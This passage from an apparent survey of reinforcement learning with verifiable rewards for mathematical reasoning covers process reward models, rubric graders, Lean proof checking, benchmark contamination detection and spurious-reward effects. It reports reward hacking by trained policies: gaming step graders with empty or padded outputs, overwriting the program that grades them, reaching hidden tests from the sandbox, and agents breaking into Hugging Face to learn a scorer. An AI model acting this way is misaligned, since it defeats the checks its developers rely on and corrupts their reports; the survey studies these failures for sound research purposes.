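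Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct and much worse when they had to justify their answer.

### Whether answer-only rewards improve reasoning

After RLVR, a model usually solves more problems on its first attempt than its base model does, but the base model often catches up or overtakes it when both get enough attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that RLVR teaches no new reasoning and only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

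Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base model's extra successes are right answers with bad reasoning. They propose CoT-pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the coin example, pass@4 was 79%. If only one of the two rollouts ending in 3/8 has correct reasoning, CoT-pass@4 is 50%.

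They also prove that rewarding answers favors correct reasoning on average. Let $c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

$$\bar{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{incorrect}} = -\frac{c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

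The proof assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, and that each group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. If $c$ is 20%, $\alpha$ is 90% and $\beta$ is 10%, rollouts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of +1.46 and the others average −0.36.

The difference $\alpha - \beta$ is Youden's J for the answer check as a test of reasoning, so the theorem closely resembles Rad and colleagues' result for random errors. It also has the same weakness, because it treats all incorrect reasoning alike. In the example, an invalid solution that reaches the right answer gets +1.69, the same as a valid solution that does. If one kind of invalid reasoning nearly always works, such as dividing by x without checking, the reward does not discourage it. If the careful method is longer and more prone to mistakes, training may even favor the shortcut. Wen and colleagues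 acknowledge that RLVR can reinforce a model's biases when they lead to right answers.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, drawing up to 1,024 solutions per problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. The base model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even when a solution counted only if every verdict on it was favorable. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics problems.

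The result depends heavily on the judge. Judging each solution several times reduces random mistakes but doesn't help if the judge misses the same kind of flaw every time. Wen and colleagues also require reasoning to be complete, so a terse but sound solution can fail, and part of the trained model's lead may come from writing out more steps.

They also repeated the DAPO training and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flaws. When all the answers in a group are correct, GRPO gives each of them zero advantage, so training on such a question can no longer remove the flaws. In *PAPO*'s experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of rollouts with zero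 advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two barely differ even at early cuts, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it started writing. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

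Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. After training, the model's answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them, and in 17 the reasoning was less sufficient for a second reader to reach the answer. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where both measures were low after training, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

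This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues, because a written argument can be valid even if the model didn't need it, and many of the puzzles were easy enough to answer directly. But it is a reason not to assume that a rise in accuracy means better reasoning. Together, the studies support a modest version of Wen and colleagues' claim, that answer-only rewards tend to improve reasoning on problems where bad reasoning seldom gives the right answer.

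### Grading each step

An alternative to checking the final answer is to reward the reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Developers usually use the lowest step score or the product of the scores as the reward for the whole solution.

Using such a score in place of the answer check can greatly reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that in a run from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when the PRM's combined score was its reward.

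Multiplying step scores may push policies toward very short outputs. If a process reward model gives every step of a sound 20-step solution 0.95, the product is only 0.36, while a single harmless sentence may get 0.98. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained on one step grader ended up writing nothing or a few meaningless characters, which the grader scored at about 0.65.

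Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME problems using only a PRM's scores. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model this small would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the result shows that the reward was misleading but, unlike the fall on GSM8K, doesn't show that the model lost ability. One of the two PRM families they tested encouraged elaborate but faulty working. The other encouraged minimal text that avoided errors by containing almost no mathematics, and it also kept giving high scores when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question.

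Adding an answer check to the step scores doesn't always prevent a collapse in accuracy. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a policy trained on step scores stopped putting its answers in a box, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%, about 37 points below answer-only training. With the answer reward added, accuracy still ended at 4.0%. Policies also learn tricks that can't be detected from any single step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the policy attempted the problem, then appended a different problem that it had already solved. The grader gave the whole text full marks, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME dropped to almost zero. The remedy was to add format rules that allowed one boxed answer and nothing after it.

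Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model only when the answer check rejects every rollout in a group. Before training, this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with their smaller model. For these groups, they add each step's score to the scores of all later steps and compare the sums across the group. They report average accuracy gains of about 20% and 12% for their two models. But if all scores are positive, extra steps increase the sum, so the method may encourage padding on problems the policy can't solve.

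Better graders should reduce these problems. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the error in a solution that people have annotated. In *GPRM* (2026), an older PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, found the error in 61.8% of flawed solutions to GSM8K problems but only 14.0% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The paper's new 14-billion-parameter grader found it in 62.3% of the GSM8K solutions and 72.5% of the Omni-MATH ones. The new grader judges each step in light of the rest of the solution, which helps most on the hard problems. But it still missed more than a quarter of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions, and a fixed test doesn't show how well it would grade a policy that learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

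### Rubrics written for each problem

A rubric lists what a good solution to a particular problem must contain. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, the items include recommended steps, common mistakes, alternative approaches and the expected answer. A language model checks that each item is correct and relevant.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write the rubrics, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions against them from 0 to 10. The model detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a PRM and 0.55 for a model that received only a list of common flaws. Of the solutions with the top score, 17.6% were flawed.

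They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with this score as the reward and compared the result with the answer-only version. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. With 1,024 attempts per AIME 2024 problem, the share of problems with at least one solution that Gemini judged valid rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

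That last figure is fragile because, as with ordinary pass@k, a single false positive makes a problem count as solved. Gemini also wrote the rubrics and scored the examples that trained the reward model, so the policy may have learned to write solutions that Gemini in particular scores highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no preference for the rubric-trained model. The fall in miracle steps is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a single favorable verdict among a thousand.

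A rubric can also be incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions and found that weak judges gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met. Stronger judges made fewer such mistakes, but the policy still learned to cover more of the listed points while its factual accuracy declined. In mathematics, the reference answer limits this danger only if it remains part of the reward.

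### Checking whole proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to compare. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this by training one model to grade proofs and another to write them. It also checks whether the faults the grader names are real, since a grader could otherwise give the right mark for an invented reason. The proof-writing model earns reward for its proof and for assessing that proof honestly. An invalid proof can still earn full reward if the grader accepts it.

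Formal proof checkers avoid this problem. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. But the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. If a translator mistakenly defines n as a natural number less than zero, any conclusion about n has a valid proof because no such n exists. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, ranging from empty statements like this one to statements that nobody could prove. The auditors had mechanical proof for 398 of the findings.

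Formal checking can also support training on ordinary problems. In another study in the survey, a program translated a model's majority answer into Lean and rewarded it only if a proof succeeded. Although Lean's kernel had checked each proof, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Training on this reward still did almost as well as training on true reference answers. One model averaged 35.40 on nine tests with this reward and 35.56 with reference answers.

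### Rewarding the reasoning that people want to monitor

Researchers also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer, including whether it cheated. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks sound, the policy may learn to write reasoning that scores well while reaching its answer some other way. In an experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased its solutions, which shows how much style can affect a grader's scores.

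OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see a model's written reasoning during training. A developer who follows this policy can still grade the solution the model then presents to the user. That solution may become more rigorous without showing how the model found it.

Yu and colleagues rewarded the reasoning for its connection to the answer by adding their two measures of this connection to the answer reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. A small amount of training on good worked solutions beforehand had a similar effect, without requiring a grader for the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

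## How answers leak into training

A checker can compare answers correctly and still reward a policy that got the answer without solving the problem. Reward leakage is reward that a policy earns because it got the reference answer from another source, such as its earlier training text.

Researchers use the word "leak" in different ways. Zhang describes reward as leaked when weak tests accept wrong programs, and Li and colleagues use "leak strings" for the wrong answers that their checker accepts. Both terms refer to false positives, whereas in most of the cases below the rewarded answer is correct.

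Leakage can change what a policy learns. Suppose a policy can't solve a hard problem but gives the correct answer from memory in two of eight rollouts. GRPO then reinforces recall, along with whatever reasoning the policy wrote to accompany the answer. Problems whose answers the policy always recalls give GRPO no signal, so partly memorized problems are more harmful. Developers who select problems by pass rate will tend to keep the partly memorized ones.

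Leakage can also inflate test scores. If a model remembers the answers to 20% of a test and can solve half of the remaining problems, it scores 60%, but it would score only about 50% on new problems of the same kind. This can happen even without leakage during reinforcement learning, because the model may have memorized the test earlier.

### Test problems among the training problems

Training sets and tests often draw on the same competitions, so a test problem can end up in the training set. Its reference answer then serves as a reward label. The policy receives only the result of whether each of its answers matched the label, not the label itself.

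This makes reinforcement learning a slow way to learn an unknown answer. With 16 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data, a policy guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 4.7% chance of ever giving the right answer to a given problem. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions, supplies the answer directly.

In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared leaks through fine-tuning with leaks through reinforcement learning. They added half the questions from six tests, mostly mathematical, either to the fine-tuning data, with solutions from a stronger model, or to the reinforcement learning data. The table shows average pass@1 on the six tests.

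| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| With test problems | None | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| Clean | With test problems | 39.7% | 37.6% |
| With test problems | Clean | 45.6% | 41.7% |

Fine-tuning on test problems raised the averages by 8.8 and 7.4 points. Adding them to reinforcement learning changed the averages by −0.8 and +2.2 points, differences that Wang and colleagues report as not significant. Their reinforcement learning runs were short, so many passes over the same problems might have a larger effect. Most of the inflation from fine-tuning remained after later training on clean problems, with the contaminated models still 5.0 and 6.3 points ahead of the clean ones.

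### Answers memorized in pretraining

The web text used for pretraining includes pages that print benchmark problems next to their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a partial-prompt test to check whether models had memorized such problems. They gave a model the first part of a problem, such as the first 60% of its text, and had it continue by choosing the most probable token at each step. They counted how often the continuation reproduced the rest of the problem exactly and how often it contained the right answer, which a model usually can't work out from part of a question.

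In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question word for word, asking for how many $n$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then reached the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. AIME 2025 and this edition of LiveMathBench, another mathematics test, were released after all three models.

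| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the same partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. Mathematical skill doesn't let a model guess the exact wording of a question, and the Qwen models' completion rates fell to zero on the new tests. This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorized many of the older problems.

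How often a model can complete a problem's text depends on how much of the problem it is given. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10.0%, although neither model's training text can have included that contest. Contest problems often end in stock phrases, which probably explains these matches. Anyone using text completion to test for leaks therefore needs a baseline from problems too new to be in the training text.

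A model that remembers a problem may also be able to solve it, so the 54.60% doesn't measure how much MATH-500 scores are inflated. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either, since it may have learned a reworded version of a problem or only its answer. Wu and colleagues built the test to explain why even random rewards can raise Qwen's scores, but memorization can also affect majority voting. In Zuo and colleagues' run on AIME 2024, the model may have recalled some of the majority answers that served as references.

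### Problem texts and hints that contain the answer

A problem's text can contain its own answer. For example, someone may turn the exercise "Show that the probability is 3/8" into a question but leave the original sentence in the text, so the model only has to copy the answer. Developers can search each problem for its reference answer, but the search will also flag many problems where a short answer such as 2 appears by chance.

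Hints carry the same risk, especially if a model learns to write them. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model, the refiner, to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them. The refiner earns a reward when the second model's answer is correct, so it could succeed by writing the answer into the question. To discourage this, the method uses the reward

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$$

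where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the second model's answer is correct and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To find $R_{\text{leak}}$, a third model computes the perplexity of the reference answer, which is low when the answer is easy to predict from the question. If the perplexity before rewriting divided by the perplexity afterwards exceeds a threshold, $R_{\text{leak}}$ is 1.

For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. If rewriting raises that probability from 2% to 80%, perplexity falls from 50 to 1.25, a ratio of 40. But a legitimate hint also makes the answer easier to predict, so a low threshold on this ratio will penalize useful rewriting, while a high one may miss a hint that gives every step except the last.

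### Tools that reach the answer or the checker

A policy with a code tool can validly solve a coin-toss problem by listing the eight outcomes of three tosses and counting those with two heads. If it instead opens a file containing the reference answer, or finds the contest problem online and copies the answer, the reward reinforces looking up answers.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited the environments (the tasks, tools and checkers) they used to train groups of cooperating agents. Reference leakage was the most widespread fault, and 60 environments returned some form of the reference to the model. They also found hidden tests that agents could reach from inside the sandbox, the isolated system where agents run code. One remedy was to limit network access. Developers can also keep references and checkers on a separate machine and search the record of tool calls for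 the reference answer.

A policy that can tamper with the checker may be able to earn reward without the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe two programming studies in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. In one, policies trained only by reinforcement learning learned to exploit this in two of eight cases. In the other, a policy's early attempts to exploit the grader failed and became rarer, but it later succeeded, and by the end it exploited the grader 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of the problems. An auditor who checked while attempts were rare could have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

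In a case outside mathematics, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal the answers.

### Repeated passes over a small training set

The reward itself can gradually reveal an answer. Xu and colleagues' runs, with eight rollouts per problem and 12 passes through the data, produced 96 verdicts on each problem. With that many, a policy can learn to match each problem with its answer, even if its working doesn't lead to that answer.

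Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, studied how a model's solutions change over repeated passes through its training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, or about six passes through the DAPO training set, and counted three-word sequences of mathematical reasoning that recurred across solutions to the same problem. After 50 steps, they found 856 such sequences for training problems and 840 for unseen ones. After 200 steps, the counts were 4,673 for training problems and 3,476 for unseen ones.

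Solutions to both kinds of problem became more uniform, so much of the change is a general effect of training. The extra uniformity on training problems may come from memorized answers, but a policy that has found a good method will also tend to reuse it. A more direct check is to compare accuracy on the training problems with accuracy on similar held-out problems. If accuracy keeps rising only on the training problems, the policy is probably memorizing.

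### Comparing old and new contests

Memorization should raise scores on old contests more than on new ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One year's contest may be harder, so they adjusted for this using human participants' results. For example, if people at a certain rank scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should score about 55% in 2024.

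Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher than expected. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that training sets are less likely to include HMMT problems.

Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so an excess of 10 percentage points is three problems. Many models had an excess, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same questions. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model would benefit. But chance or difficulty can hardly explain an excess of 40 points, and Wu and colleagues, using a separate test, found memorized problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

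Some of the excess may instead arise because developers often use AIME 2024 to choose between training settings or model versions, which favors whatever happens to do well on those 30 problems. Balunovic and colleagues also count this as contamination, although the model need not have trained on any of the answers.

### Searching the training data

Developers who have both datasets can look for test problems in the training set, typically by searching for long runs of words that appear in both. This finds copies but misses paraphrases. For example, "A fair coin is tossed three times. What is the probability of exactly two heads?" and "If Ana flips a penny thrice, how likely is a single tail?" share almost no words, but they have the same answer for the same reason. The search can also mistake a different problem for a copy, because changing "three times" to "five times" in the first question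 leaves most of the wording intact but changes the answer from 3/8 to 5/16.

A search that compares meaning, for instance with a language model, can catch the penny problem. It will also flag some problems that are only similar, so someone must decide how much similarity to allow. When Albalak and colleagues filtered problems for Big-Math, they found that such variants are common in large collections.

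A developer can delete the matches before reinforcement learning. Cleaning a pretraining corpus is much harder because of its size. Outsiders can't search unpublished training data, so they have to look for traces of it in the model.

### Testing a model for problems used in reinforcement learning

Older tests for contamination measure how probable a text is under the model. Pretraining and fine-tuning raise the probability of the texts in their training data, so an unusually high probability suggests the model has seen a text. RLVR instead reinforces solutions the model wrote itself, so the model has no fixed solution text to learn. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained Qwen2-7B with RLVR on MATH-500 problems and found little for probability-based tests to detect. According to *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), traces of RLVR training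 are more likely to appear in how the model responds to a problem.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Self-Critique. The model is prompted for a solution, then shown that solution and prompted for a different one. At each token of both solutions, the test computes the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the two sequences of entropies are very similar, the test treats the problem as likely training data, because the model seems stuck on one line of reasoning.

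The researchers measure success by AUC, the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen training problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, over two years of AIME and two kinds of logic puzzle. For each AIME year, they trained on 15 problems and held back the other 15. With so few problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% margin of error of almost 0.2 either way.

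Min-kNN Distance, a test by Zhang and colleagues, relies on solutions becoming more alike as a model trains on a problem. It samples 32 solutions to a problem and measures the distance from each to its nearest neighbor, which is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other divided by the length of the longer one. It then averages the ten smallest distances, and a low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. The test needs only the model's outputs. Rewording the training problems reduced its AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71.

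The next table shows average results from Zhang and colleagues' comparison. For four published models, they took the unseen problems from different sources than the training problems. In the four controlled tests, both sets of problems came from the same kind of logic puzzle.

| Test | Published models | Controlled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the model's output | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Self-Critique | 0.52 | 0.50 |
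| Min-kNN Distance | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Self-Critique did no better than guessing here, although it averaged 0.66 on the same puzzles and base models in Tao and colleagues' own study. Perplexity also did little better than guessing in the controlled tests but reached 0.67 on the published models. That score probably reflects, in part, the difference between the sources or pretraining on some of the problems. The 0.68 is therefore the safer estimate for Min-kNN Distance.

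*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal activations, including how much they change when key information in the problem is blanked out. The best AUC was 0.80, on one of three models, where the test caught 46% of training problems at a 5% false-alarm rate. The study compared 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026, so the test may also have detected differences between the sources of the problems.

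Even if these rates are accurate, they are too low to judge single problems. If 50 of 500 benchmark problems had leaked, the detector would flag about 23 of them and about 23 clean ones. Detectors are more useful for deciding whether a whole benchmark was in the training data, because small differences add up over many problems. But this requires comparison with unseen problems of the same style and difficulty, and a negative result isn't conclusive, since Wang and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning weakens the signals left by contamination during fine-tuning.

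### Using problems that the model can't have seen

A program can generate new problems after a model's release, so the model can't have memorized them. Wu and colleagues' generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those integers. The problems test only arithmetic, and their answers often have so many decimals that exact matches are rare. Wu and colleagues had to give partial reward for close answers when they trained on these problems. Generators that vary existing problems can cover more mathematics, but Balunovic and colleagues point out that the variants still rely on the same reasoning as the originals.

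New contests offer problems that experts have checked for originality. MathArena tests models within a few hours or days of a contest, before developers are likely to have trained on its problems. Even so, a search with OpenAI's Deep Research tool found 8 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem online in similar form. Most were easy, and they did not affect the overall results.

However, new problems are scarce, with 30 to 40 in each of the four main contests. Leading models already averaged about 91% on these contests in 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues expected such contests to become too easy as early as 2026. A contest is also new only for models that predate it, because later models may train on its problems once they are online.

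Private test sets last longer because their owners don't publish the answers. Such sets are expensive to build. Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. Outsiders can't reproduce the results or check the reference answers for errors. Balunovic and colleagues also object that owners can give some developers access and not others. When an owner tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, though not the answers.

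## Why random and wrong rewards sometimes raise scores

Training can raise a model's test score even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which matters because most studies of checker errors have used Qwen models.

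### The rewards and their results

Shao and colleagues trained the model on DeepScaleR for 300 steps, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how each reward worked and how much the score rose.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its answer matches the reference | +29.1 |
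| Majority | Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong | Its answer matches that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A random draw succeeds, with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Format | It contains a box that isn't empty | +13.8 |

The score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the chance of a random reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, but nothing changed at 0%. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in each step contains a rewarded rollout.

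On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and the format, wrong and random rewards each added about 10. But on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues consider differences of less than about two points unreliable because the test has only 30 problems.

Most other models didn't benefit in the same way. The general models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained clearly from every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, whose training data is public, gained substantially only from correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse with format, wrong or random rewards. When Shao and colleagues reran Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method, it also worked on Qwen models but mostly failed on others.

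### Why no gain was expected

A random reward with a 50% chance accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so J is zero. Suppose it accepts four of the eight rollouts on the problem about three coin tosses. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The two correct rollouts are no more likely than the others to be accepted, so over many groups every rollout's average advantage is zero. It doesn't help that a strong model's rewarded solutions are mostly correct, because its penalized solutions are too.

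Wrong rewards should do even worse. They never accept a correct answer and sometimes accept a wrong one, so J is negative and accuracy should fall.

Rad et al. and Lv et al. trained models with a J of zero, and those models learned little or nothing, as the theory predicts.

Wrong rewards raise scores partly because some of the "wrong" answers were right. When Zhu and Kang removed such answers, the gap between wrong and correct rewards on MATH-500 grew from five points to about nine. Shao and colleagues also suggest that wrong labels can work like a format reward, because a rollout earns nothing unless the checker can find its answer. They add that many wrong labels are close to the true value, so the reasoning behind them is largely sound. These explanations do not account for the gain from random rewards.

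### How clipping could favor existing habits

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of updates, favors whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs, the policy wrote 1,024 rollouts at a time, and the training program then made eight updates from them. For each token, the program computes the ratio $R$ of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote it. With advantage $A$, the token contributes

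$$\min\big(R\,A,\ \text{clip}(R,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the training objective. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Once clipping replaces the ratio with a constant, changing the token's probability no longer changes the objective, and the token gets no further push.

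Random rewards make the positive and negative advantages equally strong on average, but clipping blocks only one of them at a time:

| Ratio | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | Blocked | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | Blocked | Down | Down |

Clipping therefore tends to return a token's probability to the allowed range, which is much wider for likely tokens. The downward push begins above 0.024 for a token with a probability of 0.02, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible. If random updates make an unlikely token more common, clipping tends to reverse the change, while a likely token can keep its gain. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the tokens in the policy's rollouts rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant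 without it.

Random rewards help only if the model's usual habits produce right answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those solutions right, compared with 28.0% of the others. With random rewards, the share containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have produced a little under half of the observed gain, raising the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%.

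Prompting had a similar effect without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every solution by saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo2-7B already wrote code in 98.0% of its solutions, but it was right only 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without, so reinforcing its use of code probably would not help.

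Habits other than writing code are also involved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from any solution containing the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped gaining from that reward. The same restriction reduced the gain from wrong rewards on AMC and AIME, but not on MATH-500. Rewarding solutions only for avoiding repetition also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models.

Shao and colleagues tested clipping directly by preventing it in three ways, and random rewards then produced no gain on average. Two of the methods made only one update from each batch, so the ratio was always 1. These runs had an eighth as many updates, which could itself explain why the scores barely moved. The third method removed clipping from the software and kept all the updates. Its results varied widely, but some runs still reached high scores, so clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though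 it may make the gain more consistent.

### Whether the clipping bias is large enough

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* called the role of clipping a conjecture. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present it as the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping can't be the explanation. They derive an upper limit on how much clipping changes the objective under random rewards and conclude that the change is too small to be a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping mainly lowers the policy's entropy, which makes its outputs more predictable but not necessarily more accurate.

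However, a small push that always favors the same habits could add up over the roughly 2,400 updates in Shao and colleagues' runs, since the rest of each update averages zero under random rewards. Runs with and without clipping are better evidence than the limit, but their results so far are mixed.

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards harm strong models less because those models write fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. They report gains for Llama models and for QwQ as well as for Qwen2.5-Math. But less harm doesn't by itself explain gains, and a strong model also writes more correct solutions for a random reward to penalize. The results are also disputed. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm, and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had evaluated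 the models.

### Different models, same random rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of the rollouts alone could explain the gains. They used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of the main pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, then tested them on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

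| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

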